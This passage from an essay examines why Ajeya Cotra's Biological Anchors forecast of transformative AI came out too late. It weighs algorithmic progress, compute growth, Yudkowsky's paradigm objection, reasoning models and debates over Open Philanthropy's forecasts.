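| Physical compute only, at Epoch's current rate | 5.0 | 1.3 | 6.5 | 2035 |
| Algorithms only, at the slower rate | 2.8 | 2.1 | 5.9 | 2036 |
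| Both of these | 5.0 | 2.1 | 10.5 | 2032 |
| Epoch's current rate and faster algorithms | 5.0 | 3.0 | 15 | 2030 |

Alexander wrote that correcting algorithms alone "would have gotten it very close", and his own numbers support this. That change moves the date from 2042 to 2033, only about a year later than correcting both does.

Whether algorithms were the larger error, however, depends on which estimates are right. Fivefold growth in physical compute and 2.1-fold algorithmic progress give almost the same total and final date as Alexander's figures, but the two inputs then matter about equally. Correcting physical compute alone gives 2035, slightly better than correcting algorithms alone. The evidence for algorithmic progress of about threefold a year is fairly broad. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates between roughly three and four times a year. If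 they are right, algorithms were the larger error even with Epoch's higher figure for physical compute.

Alexander said in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that he thought the forecast "still would have been way too late" even if Cotra had rounded the ImageNet rate up instead of down. A halving time of 12 months, which she could reasonably have defended in 2020, means twofold algorithmic progress a year. Combined with 2.8-fold growth in physical compute, this moves the date in the example to 2036. That is four years later than the fully corrected date but six years earlier than the original one, so a better guess from the evidence she had would have removed more than half of the error.

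### Correcting Cotra's own inputs

The example starts from 2042, about ten years before the median in Cotra's model. The difference arises mainly because she expected growth to slow. In Davidson's Open Philanthropy summary, her model reaches a requirement of 10^33 FLOP in 2043, 10^36 in 2050 and 10^39 in 2062. Going from 10^23 to 10^36 in thirty years requires average growth of 2.7-fold a year. At that rate, an increase of twelve orders of magnitude would take until about 2048.

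Cotra's limits on algorithmic progress also delay the date. At her assumed pace, algorithms reach the medium-horizon anchor's 1,000-fold limit around 2040. Spending reaches its cap a few years later, and effective compute then grows only about 1.4-fold a year, mostly from cheaper chips. Each further factor of ten takes more than seven years, so even a small shortfall in probability pushes the median well into the 2050s. She also gave 10% of her probability to none of the anchors, which adds to the delay.

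Crox reran Davidson's model, not Cotra's, but Cotra's inputs are simple enough for a rough recalculation. She forecast physical compute of 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, growing about 1.8-fold a year after that. The table shows when effective compute reaches 10^35 FLOP. It assumes algorithmic progress stops suddenly at her limit, though in her spreadsheet it levels off gradually. The last two rows start from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025.

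| Change to Cotra's inputs | Year |
|---|---|
| None | 2046 |
| Algorithms improve threefold a year, with her limit | 2046 |
| Algorithms improve threefold a year, without the limit | 2033 |
| Physical compute keeps growing fivefold a year, with her algorithms | 2034 |
| Physical compute grows fivefold and algorithms improve threefold, without the limit | 2030 |

The second row is a problem for the single-parameter claim. Correcting only the speed of algorithmic progress leaves the date at 2046, because algorithms would reach their limit before then either way, in 2026 instead of 2040. Developers would still have to supply 10^32 FLOP of physical compute. Faster algorithms would raise the probability of an early date but hardly move the middle of the forecast. The rate and the limit are two inputs, though it's fair to count them as one judgement about algorithms.

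With the limit removed, correcting the algorithms input gives 2033, the same year as in the constant-growth example. The results match because Cotra expected physical compute to grow quickly until 2025, which makes up for the slow growth she expected afterwards.

The fourth row suggests that her assumed slowdown in physical compute contributed almost as much to her error as her estimate of algorithms. But developers probably couldn't have met the requirement by that date through spending alone. Nine more years of fivefold annual growth would take the largest run to about 10^33 FLOP. Starting from Cotra's corrected 2025 price and using Epoch's recent rate of improvement in chips, that run would cost about $7 trillion, far above her spending cap. In the last row, better algorithms contribute much more, and the run in 2030 would cost about $60 billion. Better algorithms therefore also let developers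 meet the requirement before spending reaches the cap, a benefit that growth rates alone don't show. This is the best argument for Alexander's emphasis on algorithms, although he doesn't make it.

The 2030 date assumes that recent growth continues for several more years, but growth in physical compute may slow sooner. Epoch AI expects that the leading laboratories could take a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years, after which their growth would depend more on chip production. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You report that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If growth in compute for the largest training runs slowed to that rate at the start of 2027 and algorithms kept improving threefold a year, effective compute would reach 10^35 FLOP in 2031. If algorithmic progress also slowed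 to 2.1-fold a year, it would get there in 2032.

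## Whether AI needed a new paradigm: Yudkowsky's objection

All these calculations treat a better method as a multiplier that makes each FLOP go further, and combine it with the gains from money and chips. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought this was a mistake. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), written as an imaginary conversation with Open Philanthropy and earlier forecasters, he argued that researchers would reach AGI by some method that uses computation differently. The amount of computation Cotra estimated for the method she considered would then be a poor guide to the date.

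### Why the brain might be a poor guide

In Yudkowsky's account, when advanced AI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. A forecaster can graph the first, but nobody has a good way to graph the other two. Studying the brain gives a rough idea of how much computation evolution's design uses, which is different from all three.

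Yudkowsky's best illustration is about energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive the year a computer can draw 20 watts. The comparison is obviously useless because people know how differently brains and chips use electricity. Yudkowsky thought brains and AI use computation just as differently, and that comparing the amounts seems reasonable only because people know so little about either.

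The analogy shows that matching the brain's use of a resource can be useless for forecasting AI, but it doesn't show that computation matters as little as electricity. AI systems have become far more capable as developers trained them with more computation, while a chip that uses more power to do the same computation is no more capable.

Yudkowsky also thought the error had a predictable direction. He suggested that researchers in 1960 knew so little that the route to AGI requiring the least computation might have been to rerun evolution, which would take about 10^43 operations. The discovery of gradient descent, the method that now trains neural networks, cut that by about ten orders of magnitude. Because knowledge is rarely lost, he expected the requirement to keep falling towards the computation needed to run a single brain. He thought three decades would be enough time for several large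 shifts in a field with so many researchers.

In Cotra's model, the compute requirement halves every two to three years. Yudkowsky argued that this was too slow, because applying the same rule to past systems led to conclusions he found absurd. It implied that researchers could have matched the language model GPT-2 without the transformer, or anything else invented after 2017, by using about twice as much compute. It also implied that the methods of 2006 could have produced professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo.

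Later measurements support Yudkowsky. Ho and colleagues give the lowest estimate of the transformer's advantage, 7.2-fold, while Gundlach and colleagues put it at about 77-fold for the training runs of 2017. For Go, Hernandez and Brown guessed that an early program would have needed at least 1,000 times as much compute. But a faster rate of progress would account for most of these gains. Threefold progress a year produces a ninefold gain in two years and about a 59,000-fold gain in ten. The examples are good evidence that Cotra's rate was too low, but weaker evidence against using a rate at all.

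A harder problem for any multiplier is that some methods stop improving however much compute they get. If the old method can never reach some level of performance, no multiplier describes the advantage of a new method that can. In 2007 the leading entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films, averaged the results of 107 models. A modern researcher would train one large network instead, but at the time larger networks did little better and deeper ones didn't work.

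### The record of earlier forecasts

Yudkowsky also objected that people had been comparing brains with computers for decades and getting the date wrong. His first example was Moravec, who used the retina to estimate that the brain performs 10^13 operations per second. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* and Alexander's review both give 2010 as Moravec's date for human-level AI. Supercomputers reached the speed he estimated in 2008, but people can have enough hardware to run a mind without knowing how to build one.

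Moravec's own book, *Mind Children* (1988), put "human equivalence" 40 years away, which means 2028 rather than 2010. Its earlier date was for hardware. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to be fast enough by 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to catch up by 2030. If 2028 was his forecast for AI itself, the best-known failure of the method may turn out to be one of the better long-range predictions in the field.

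Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, calculated in 2001 that matching a brain would take 2 × 10^16 operations per second, and that a $1,000 computer would provide this in 2023. An Nvidia H100 costs many times $1,000 and performs about a twentieth as many operations per second. Kurzweil was too optimistic about the price of hardware, so his forecast is a poor test of forecasting AI by comparison with the brain. Yudkowsky's third example is an unnamed person who, in about 2006, estimated the computation in evolution at roughly 10^43 operations and concluded that AGI was a long way off.

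Yudkowsky also cited a half-joking law from the writer Charles Platt, that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years ahead. Cotra's forecast, made in 2020, was for 2050, exactly thirty years ahead. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky answered that his own median was about forty years away, and that several people who had used Cotra's analysis had medians of fifteen years or less. His better argument was that if AGI does arrive in the next few decades, people who said "a few decades" in the 1980s and 1990s were roughly right, so resembling them doesn't discredit a forecast.

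Yudkowsky's own early forecasts were no better. In 1999, aged nineteen, he called 2020 the most realistic date for an AI that improves itself beyond human level. He brings this up himself in the dialogue and objects to anyone treating his mistake as proof that nobody else can do better.

### Karnofsky's upper limit

Karnofsky's main reply was that Cotra never assumed AI would arrive by the method whose cost she estimated, which was training a brain-sized network by brute force. By the time a developer can afford that, somebody will probably have built transformative AI, either that way or more cheaply. A new paradigm could only make it arrive sooner, so her calculation was meant to give a soft upper limit on the date, not to pinpoint the year.

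Karnofsky quotes the report to show that Cotra had said much of this. She wrote that considering only one route among many should make her probabilities too low, and she called the result a rough central estimate only because other considerations should make them too high. She expected the model to overstate the chance of transformative AI in 2025 and understate it in 2075, by which time researchers would probably have found an entirely different path.

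The upper limit holds only if the brute-force route would work, which Yudkowsky doubted. He expected that a network with exactly GPT-3's design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would mostly stop improving at about the level he imagined for GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Karnofsky thought something close to GPT-3's design was a strong contender, especially with decades to refine it. This is their most important disagreement, and neither offered much evidence.

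No developer is known to have trained a language model with the 3 × 10^14 parameters Cotra had in mind, so nobody has tested Yudkowsky's prediction directly. But developers have gone far beyond GPT-3, and the scaling laws have mostly held, according to the Astral Codex Ten essay. That favours Karnofsky so far. He also doubted that a new paradigm would dominate by 2040, because neural networks had already produced most of the breakthroughs for nearly a decade. He thought the more frequent paradigm changes before 2012 probably reflected a lack of progress.

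If the forecast is only an upper limit, AGI in 2030 would not contradict it. But Cotra used 2050 as her median, and an upper limit is little help to a foundation that wants to know the chance of transformative AI by 2036. Karnofsky also wrote in the same period that he had little sympathy for anyone who gave transformative AI more than a 50% chance by 2036, a position that an upper limit on the date can't support. He admitted in his reply that the report gave no positive argument to change the minds of people who had other reasons for expecting AI soon. His case against early dates rested mostly on the lack of strong arguments for them and on where he placed the burden of proof.

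### What changed in 2024

Alexander concludes in 2026 that no paradigm shift of the kind Yudkowsky expected has occurred. He had understood Yudkowsky to mean something like the invention of the aeroplane, which people could not build in 1900 but could in 1920. He finds that progress has been smooth and measurable, with only two noticeable bends in the trends. The size of training runs began to grow faster around 2010, which Cotra already knew about. The length of tasks that models could complete began to grow faster around 2024, when developers started using more inference-time compute.

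A language model produces its answer one word or word fragment at a time, with one pass through the network for each. Earlier chatbots usually began answering at once, but a reasoning model first writes out its working, sometimes for thousands of words. It can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. Each new word depends on the earlier ones, so longer working allows more steps of computation in sequence. The model stays the same, but each answer takes more computation.

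Developers use reinforcement learning to teach models how to use this working. They give the model a task with a result they can check, such as answering a maths question or writing a program that passes a test. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely and the steps in failed ones less likely. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text that people have already written, whereas reinforcement learning lets it find problem-solving methods that were not in that text.

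Alexander finds this change interesting but thinks it probably did not cause much of Cotra's error. Her model didn't measure inference-time compute, and the gain was probably too small to matter in a forecast that covers twelve orders of magnitude.

### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky objected in the comments under the essay. He said that inference-time compute and reinforcement learning on written reasoning were exactly what he had meant by algorithms that consume compute in a different way. He recalled discussing the idea in the 2010s with Paul Christiano, who hoped that developers would train AI only to imitate people. Yudkowsky had told him that developers would reward whatever reasoning led to success. He said he left this out of his 2021 critique because there were many other possibilities and he didn't want to draw attention to the idea.

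Alexander replied that he had edited the passage slightly. He had been unsure whether inference-time compute counted as a paradigm shift, but a line in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* had persuaded him that it didn't. In that line, Yudkowsky wrote that improved versions of "mixture of experts", a technique that divides a network into parts and uses only some of them for each input, would be "very much within the deep learning paradigm". Alexander took this to mean that Yudkowsky was predicting something more radical, and reasoning models are also a form of deep learning. The essay now says that inference-time compute falls short of the insight he "interpreted Yudkowsky as predicting".

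Yudkowsky answered that Alexander had drawn the wrong lesson from the line, and blamed his own writing. In the same sentence, he had written that even such a small shift would invalidate Open Philanthropy's calculation if it cut costs by more than half in two years. He argued that a technique could stay within deep learning and still invalidate the forecast, because "the bio-anchors paradigm" was much narrower than deep learning. He called this the largest and earliest reason Cotra's forecast failed.

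The 2021 text supports his reading of the line. It also confirms that he kept ideas to himself, since he wrote that he would not have mentioned mixture of experts if he had thought it promising. (Many leading open-weight models, including DeepSeek's, now use it.) But this policy makes his foresight hard to check. The dialogue doesn't mention training models on their own reasoning, and a prediction that some new method will use compute differently fits many later inventions.

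Whether reasoning models are a new paradigm depends on what the term means. Alexander uses it for deep learning as a whole, while Yudkowsky means the particular training method whose compute needs Cotra estimated. They agree on what developers did in 2024. There is enough evidence to give a rough answer on whether that work explains why the forecast was late.

### How much reasoning added

When OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, it published two charts of the model's scores on the AIME, a difficult math contest for American school students. Giving the finished model about 100 times as much computation to produce its answers raised its score from roughly 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much reinforcement learning in training raised it from about 33% to 66%. In a later chart for the model o3, the score rose from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning grew by four orders of magnitude.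 So reinforcement learning had to grow by about twice as many orders of magnitude as inference-time compute to produce the same improvement.

The first reasoning models needed very little extra training, perhaps 1% as much as pretraining. In one comparison, though, the reasoning model wrote about 30 times as much as its base model, and this longer reasoning accounted for most of the improvement. By July 2025, xAI's own chart for Grok 4 showed about as much reinforcement learning as pretraining. From there, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning makes the whole training run 5.5 times as large, so the period of gains from little extra training was largely over.

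This must be converted into training compute to compare it with Cotra's forecast. Epoch AI has estimated that about 1,000 times as much inference compute is equivalent to 100 times as much training compute. At that rate, writing 30 times as much is equivalent to roughly a tenfold increase in training compute (30^(2/3) ≈ 9.7), which is also the figure Anson Ho and Arden Berg gave for the move to reasoning models.

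A more generous estimate counts all the growth in reinforcement learning up to late 2025, which was perhaps a millionfold from a tiny base. At the exchange rates above, that is equivalent to increasing inference-time compute about 1,000-fold, or training compute 100-fold. The next table converts both estimates into years of growth in effective compute, using Davidson's starting growth rate and the two rates in Alexander's essay.

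| Value of reasoning, as training compute | At 2.5-fold growth a year | At 3.6-fold | At 10.7-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.5 years | 1.8 years | 1.0 year |
| 100-fold | 5.0 years | 3.6 years | 1.9 years |

Reasoning therefore accounts for one or two of the twelve orders of magnitude, and at most about five years of the roughly twenty-year miss. In Davidson's model, the optional feature for trading training compute against time spent on each answer similarly brought the date forward by about five years. METR's measurements also show a modest change. The doubling time fell from about seven months to five, so two years at the new pace bring as much progress as 2.8 years at the old one.

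Yudkowsky's condition is still met. If the compute required halves every two years, a tenfold saving takes 6.6 years, and reasoning models delivered one much faster. But ordinary pretraining also improved much faster than Cotra assumed. The estimate of threefold progress a year excludes reasoning, yet combined with the faster growth in physical compute, it is enough to bring the date in the constant-growth example to 2032. Since correcting the forecast without reasoning removes most of the error, reasoning can't have been the largest reason for it. Alexander is right on this point, although a hundredfold gain would be noticeable even in a forecast that covers twelve orders of magnitude.

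These conversions are rough. They come mostly from mathematics, where answers are easy to check and reasoning helps a great deal, so they may overstate the gain on other work. They may also overstate how much computation reasoning will require in the long run, because developers can train the next model on one model's long reasoning, and the next model may then need less of it. The most serious doubt is whether a larger model without reasoning would eventually do as well, which converting reasoning into training compute assumes. If such a model would have levelled off first, as Yudkowsky expected, no multiplier can express the full value of reasoning. Nobody has run the expensive experiment that would settle this.

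Cotra's framework can accommodate reinforcement learning more easily than Yudkowsky suggests, because rewarding a model only for its final answer amounts to training with a longer horizon. But her model did not include Davidson's way of making up for less training by using more compute on each answer.

### The either-or argument

Alexander still credits Yudkowsky with a sound argument for a date before 2050. Either deep learning would lead to AGI quickly, or it would take until the 2050s and researchers would probably find something better in the meantime. Alexander thinks the first happened, so Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's forecast was too late, even though the new paradigm he expected never appeared.

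This gives him a little too much credit, because the argument leaves out the possibility that deep learning stalls and nobody finds a replacement for decades. Yudkowsky thought that scaling up GPT-3's design would probably not work, so he was relying mainly on a new method. Yet he wrote that he could say far less about when one would arrive than about whether it existed. His dates were tentative. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he wrote that if AGI came from something as inefficient as gradient descent, it would probably come before 2040, and he put three question marks after the year. Alexander's 2022 review on Astral Codex Ten mentions an even-odds bet on 2030 that Yudkowsky made, not entirely seriously, with the economist Bryan Caplan.

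The first possibility favours Cotra most. Yudkowsky wrote that if then-current methods led to AGI by 2025, her prediction must have failed for a reason other than a new paradigm. According to Alexander, that is more or less what is happening, and the reason is that she got a growth rate wrong, which she could have corrected without changing her method.

In the dialogue, the imaginary Open Philanthropy raises the best objection to the either-or argument. Somebody in 1988 could have told Moravec that engineers would find a design that needed less computing power than the brain's, so AGI would arrive before 2010. Yudkowsky gives the objection some weight, and recalls that as a teenager he owned a T-shirt with "Singularity 2005" spray-painted on it.

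## Why the error was not caught, and what it says about forecasting

Cotra acknowledged that algorithmic progress was the input she had studied least, but she didn't establish how far the date would move if her estimate of it was badly wrong. Forecasters usually find this out with a sensitivity analysis. In the simplest version, they change one input, leave the others alone and see how the answer changes. In a more formal version, they give every input a probability distribution, run the model thousands of times with values drawn at random, and calculate how much of the spread in the answers comes from each input. An input that causes a lot of the spread deserves more research.

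Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that Cotra tested her inputs "at least in spirit". She discussed which ones mattered most and gave readers a model they could adjust themselves. Her aggressive settings put the median at 2040, and her conservative settings put it at 2080. But such a test covers only the values somebody thinks to try, and correcting the growth rates brings the date to about 2030, a decade earlier than her aggressive settings did.

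### Hobbhahn's 2022 critique

Marius Hobbhahn, now at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, adapted Cotra's code to reflect his own views. He presented a best guess and a more aggressive version in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022).

| | Cotra, 2020 | Hobbhahn, best guess | Hobbhahn, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years for algorithms to double in efficiency | 2 to 3.5 | 1.3 to 1.6 | 1 to 1.3 |
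| Years for FLOP per dollar to double | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Model's computation, compared with a brain's | 10 times | a third | a tenth |
| Weight on the genome and evolution anchors | 20% | 4% | 4% |
| 10% chance by | 2032 | 2025 | before 2025 |
| 50% chance by | 2052 | 2036 | 2032 |
| 75% chance by | 2085 | 2052 | 2038 |

Alexander rightly credits Hobbhahn with guessing that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected, but Hobbhahn's best guess works out to 1.5-fold to 1.7-fold a year. That is close to the old ImageNet trend and only about half of Epoch's threefold figure. By 2036, it would make algorithms about eight times more efficient than they would be under Cotra's 24-month halving time.

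The smaller model matters much more. By Cotra's estimate, a model that takes a tenth of the computation to run takes about a hundredth as much to train, so going from ten times a brain's computation to a third of a brain's cuts the training requirement roughly a thousandfold. Hobbhahn argued that a person learns from little data and can't split the learning among many copies, so human brains may have to be larger than a network that can learn from more data and split the work. He therefore reached an earlier date mostly by changing the half of the forecast that Alexander thinks Cotra got right.

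Hobbhahn also called the model overconfident because it used single values for the trends in chip prices and algorithms rather than distributions. The 10% and 75% points of Cotra's forecast are 53 years apart, but the forecast gave no weight to the possibility that effective compute would grow much faster than she expected.

Hobbhahn also kept single values in his version and adjusted manually for the missing uncertainty. His personal forecast gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2028, 50% by 2041 and 75% by 2058. In December 2023 he moved his median to 2030 or earlier. He also withdrew his only argument for a later date, which was that chips would improve more slowly, because it ignored the less precise number formats that AI developers use. He thought there was a substantial chance that AI able to automate most current jobs would appear before 2026, but none did.

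### What an uncertain growth rate does to the date

The constant-growth example shows what distributions could have added. Suppose again that effective compute starts at 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and physical compute grows 2.8-fold a year. The forecaster doesn't know how fast algorithms improve, so considers halving times from 4 to 24 months, with 12 months as the best guess. The table gives the year in which effective compute reaches each of three possible training requirements.

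| Training requirement | Halving every 24 months | Every 12 months | Every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^31 FLOP | 2033 | 2031 | 2026 |
| 10^35 FLOP | 2040 | 2036 | 2029 |
| 10^38 FLOP | 2045 | 2040 | 2031 |

A forecaster who was certain that AGI needed 10^35 FLOP, but didn't know the growth rate, would still have a range of eleven years, from 2029 to 2040. A forecaster who knew the growth rate but not the requirement would have a range of nine years, as in the middle column, even though the requirement there varies by a factor of ten million.

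Alexander suggests that if Cotra had used distributions, a formal analysis would have identified these growth rates as crucial. The table supports him, but only if the analysis starts with a range this wide, and Cotra would have had to be less sure of her estimate to use one. Her own halving times ran from 24 to 42 months. With a requirement of 10^35 FLOP, those two values give dates less than three years apart, so a formal analysis of her range would have led her to conclude that algorithmic progress hardly mattered.

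A wider range would have mattered most for the early dates that Open Philanthropy cared about. Suppose Cotra had given a one-in-ten chance to a halving time of 4 months, with no limit on the total gain. With that halving time, effective compute passes 10^36 FLOP by 2030, which meets the compute requirement in about half of her distribution. Even if she had kept her original 8% for the other nine cases in ten, the overall probability of transformative AI by 2030 would have risen to about 12%.

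Readers did question the rate in the comments under Cotra's 2022 update. One had heard from Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI that newer data suggested algorithmic efficiency doubled every year, and asked whether Cotra still assumed 2.5 years. Another replied with the faster results for transformers in Hernandez and Brown's paper. A third suggested building the model from 2018 information alone and checking it against 2020. That would have been a reasonable test of the growth rates, though two years of data would be little help in checking a date in the 2050s.

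### Whether the date came first

One commenter on Alexander's essay instead suggested that social pressure had more or less settled Cotra's conclusion in advance. On this view, if she had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, she would have adjusted some other input until the date looked reasonable again. The commenter saw this as the motivated thinking that most people do most of the time, not as deceit. As evidence, the commenter pointed out that Cotra later revised her estimates in the direction that opinion around her was moving, as did Carlsmith, who had put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% in another Open Philanthropy report.

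Alexander replied that he had found this accusation less convincing the more he looked into it. Cotra had only one usable study of algorithmic progress, so she could not easily have chosen another value, and her other inputs were roughly right. He added that anyone can make the same accusation against any forecast, and nobody can completely rule it out.

The reader answered that Cotra had more freedom than this suggests. Her 2022 update changed her forecast date considerably, and none of her main reasons for the change was simply faster algorithmic progress.

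In that update, Cotra gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. Stein-Perlman (2022) shared the update in a forum post, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. Another user, Yonatan Cale, asked him to consider putting the 15% in the title so that nobody would think they were safe until 2040.

Her most important reason was that she no longer thought the model had to match a remote worker. Automating most of machine-learning research would be enough, because AI progress would then speed up so much that the remaining capabilities would soon follow. A model for that job could be smaller. It also wouldn't need to learn new skills as efficiently as a person, so she gave more weight to training on short examples and added an anchor for a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain.

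Cotra also corrected her starting price for computation and expected profitable AI to attract more research money, which would speed up progress in both chips and algorithms. Chinchilla scaling, however, moved the forecast later, because it implied that a network of a given size needs more training data than she had assumed. A reader found it strange that a more efficient way to train models should make the forecast later. This happened because Cotra took the size of the model from the brain and then asked how much data that size required. If she had instead fixed the level of performance, the same discovery would have made the forecast earlier.

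The reader is right that there were several ways to get an earlier date in 2020. This shows that Cotra could have adjusted the result, but not that she did. She describes pressure in both directions when she later revised her forecast. A large revision would make the earlier forecast look unreasonable, which was a reason to move slowly. But most of her friends already expected AI soon, and for two years she had heard constant criticism that her dates were too late and very little that they were too early. That might help explain the revision, but we can infer little from it about the pressures on her in 2020. She and Carlsmith also revised their views before the release of ChatGPT changed public opinion, as the reader acknowledged.

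The better evidence for social pressure is that most of the errors, including several smaller ones Alexander notes, made the forecast too late. Ordinary caution could produce the same pattern, though, because people who extrapolate fast trends tend to assume the trends will slow down. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated the growth in training costs by much more than Cotra did, and they had no foundation's position to protect.

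### Open Philanthropy's beliefs and its grants

A similar argument had begun two months before the essay. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) claimed that Open Philanthropy had expected AGI in about thirty years and put the chance of AI ruining humanity below 10%. He also claimed that these beliefs controlled its funding and crowded out better ones. He recalled staff telling him that the reports by Cotra and Carlsmith represented the foundation's view, and he asked people who knew otherwise to correct him.

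Open Philanthropy had publicly allowed for earlier dates, but Yudkowsky did not think this helped. He compared this to a man in an expensive suit speaking up on a ship that has hit an iceberg. While somebody is trying to get the passengers into lifeboats, the man announces that, by his expert analysis, the ship has a 10% chance of sinking within a week. The man has admitted the danger, but passengers who might have moved now stay where they are.

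A former researcher at CHAI, an AI safety centre that Open Philanthropy funded, agreed with Yudkowsky about the beliefs. He doubted that they much affected technical grants, because people usually choose work that would help if AI came early, when their choices matter most. He also remembered asking someone at the foundation for an opinion and getting no answer, because the foundation didn't want grantees to copy its views. Another participant pointed to Karnofsky's 2016 statement that the chance of AI within twenty years was important to how highly he ranked the whole cause.

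Karnofsky replied that in 2021 he had put the chance of transformative AI at 50% by 2060 and at least 10% by 2036. He now puts it above 50% by about 2031. He accepted that his forecast might count as bad, depending on how foreseeable the change was, but argued that a bad forecast need not lead to bad decisions. A trader can decide whether to buy a share, and how to limit the risk, without predicting its exact price. Between 2016 and 2022 he had spent a lot of time asking what the foundation should do if transformative AI were ten, five or three years away. He thought following the advice of people who expected it sooner would often have been worse, because many of them favoured alignment research over policy or wanted the foundation to spend money as fast as it could.

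This is a good defence of the grants, though Karnofsky was judging his own decisions and the discussion includes no systematic record of them. It is a weaker answer to Yudkowsky's complaint about public influence, because a foundation can prepare privately for transformative AI to arrive early while its best-known report persuades other people that it is decades away.

The discussion also contains some evidence about social pressure. An engineer who had worked on Davidson's model, which gave an earlier date than Cotra's, said that its basic argument was in place by December 2021 and that the report was nearly final before ChatGPT came out. It is therefore unlikely that Open Philanthropy held the report back until early dates became respectable. But another participant recalled a private talk in 2018 by two people close to the foundation who wanted to take early dates seriously. They insisted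 on confidentiality because they feared that saying so openly would attract others to AI without making them worry about the risk. If this is accurate, published forecasts may have given later dates than some private ones even if nobody altered a model.

Yudkowsky suspected that the superforecasters had given Open Philanthropy the answers it wanted. Another participant objected that their forecasts would then have been closer to the foundation's own, but they had predicted much slower progress. Yudkowsky answered that the foundation might secretly have wanted critics who thought AI was even further away. But one could just as easily argue that it wanted more alarming forecasts, to make its own look moderate. Social pressure can explain almost any result this way, so showing that it influenced the forecasts requires more specific evidence than the direction of their error.

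### A model that could give 2030 or 2050

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said in the comments under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* that he had built on Cotra's work. He had changed each input in her spreadsheet to a value he thought more accurate, which moved the median from 2050 to about 2030. Years earlier, he had compared her framework to a climate model, and other methods to extending a graph of past temperatures. He thought everybody's dates should come from some version of her framework.

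His recollection suggests that a reader could have corrected the forecast without rejecting the method. In response, another participant asked why, if the same model can give either 2030 or 2050, forecasters don't admit that they start with an intuition and then look for inputs to match it. Kokotajlo answered that, as far as he could tell, working with the model had changed his intuitions. He accepted that people tend to fit models to what they already believe, and saw the model partly as a way to express and refine those beliefs.

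Kokotajlo had praised the framework for assuming very little. For instance, someone who thinks data will limit AI progress can raise the training requirement and have it fall as fast as data collection improves. That flexibility is useful in an argument, but because the framework can represent nearly every opinion, readers can't use it to determine which one is right.

One participant compared the Biological Anchors forecast to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying factors such as the share of planets that develop life. Drake's original inputs gave anything from a thousand to a hundred million civilisations, and astronomers have found no reliable sign of any. The equation may still be correct, because even a correct equation gives an uncertain answer when its inputs are uncertain.

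Cotra's model is in a better position, because researchers can measure some of its inputs. They have measured the size of training runs since 2020 and, less precisely, algorithmic progress. Nobody can yet measure how much compute is required to train AGI, and much of the disagreement is about that requirement. Kokotajlo had long argued that Cotra's distribution for it was much too high, and Hobbhahn also moved his date mainly by lowering it. Crox reached 2030 partly with a lower requirement and partly with faster growth, while the constant-growth example reaches 2030 with the requirement still at 10^35 FLOP. Several people arrived at about 2030, but their agreement on the date is weaker confirmation than it looks because they disagree about how much compute AGI needs.

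The model is most useful for showing people who forecast different dates what they disagree about. When they disagree about growth rates, a few years of data can settle much of the dispute. The former CHAI researcher defended the model on roughly these grounds, as the worst way to forecast AI except for all the others. He also thought its main fault was leaving out the speed-up from AI that was not yet transformative, the explanation Alexander rejects.

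### Alexander's lessons

Alexander is encouraged about forecasting, because with one or two growth rates corrected, the forecast would still have looked valuable six years later. He contrasts this with the views of critics who dismissed AI forecasts as hype or scaremongering, or who said that probabilities merely hide ignorance.

The comparison makes the model look somewhat better than it should. Transformative AI has not arrived, so when Alexander says that the corrected model works, he means that it agrees with what many informed people now expect. Those people have seen the same growth in computing that the corrected inputs reflect, so their agreement isn't an independent test. Cotra's accurate forecast of the size of the largest training run of 2025 is better evidence, because she made it in advance and the run has happened.

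Yudkowsky draws nearly the opposite lesson, that a forecaster is better off saying "I don't know" than publishing many mistaken claims. Another participant in the 2025 discussion replied that Yudkowsky had implied dates of his own, through his bet on 2030 and a 2022 tweet doubting that children conceived then would live to see kindergarten. Both were partly jokes, and the participant did not think a joke should score better than a long report with explicit assumptions. That view is fair to Cotra, whose readers could find her error because she wrote down the rate, its source and her doubts about it.

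Alexander also warns against what he calls the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy, in which somebody notices that a forecast could be wrong, concludes that the future is uncertain, and carries on as if nothing unusual will happen. But a forecast of 2050 can be wrong because the right answer is 2030. He considers this warning more important than deciding exactly how far to trust forecasts.

Alexander is right about the logic, and Cotra's forecast is a good example. People who distrusted it in 2022 had no good reason to assume that the true date must be later. But uncertainty doesn't make early dates more likely than late ones either. If the forecaster in the table had considered 0.5, 1 and 1.5 halvings a year equally likely, the dates for 10^35 FLOP would have been 2040, 2036 and 2033, with the late date further from the middle than the early one. In 2020, the reason to allow for faster growth was specific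 evidence, such as the translation results in Hernandez and Brown. People who expect a late date because they have evidence that chip production or investment will slow aren't committing the fallacy.

The case for preparing early rests more on the stakes. People who prepare for transformative AI in 2050 lose twenty years they were counting on if it arrives in 2030, while those who prepare for 2030 waste some effort if it arrives in 2050 but still have time to change course. Karnofsky followed this reasoning when he planned for three, five and ten years, without having to believe that any of those dates was likely.

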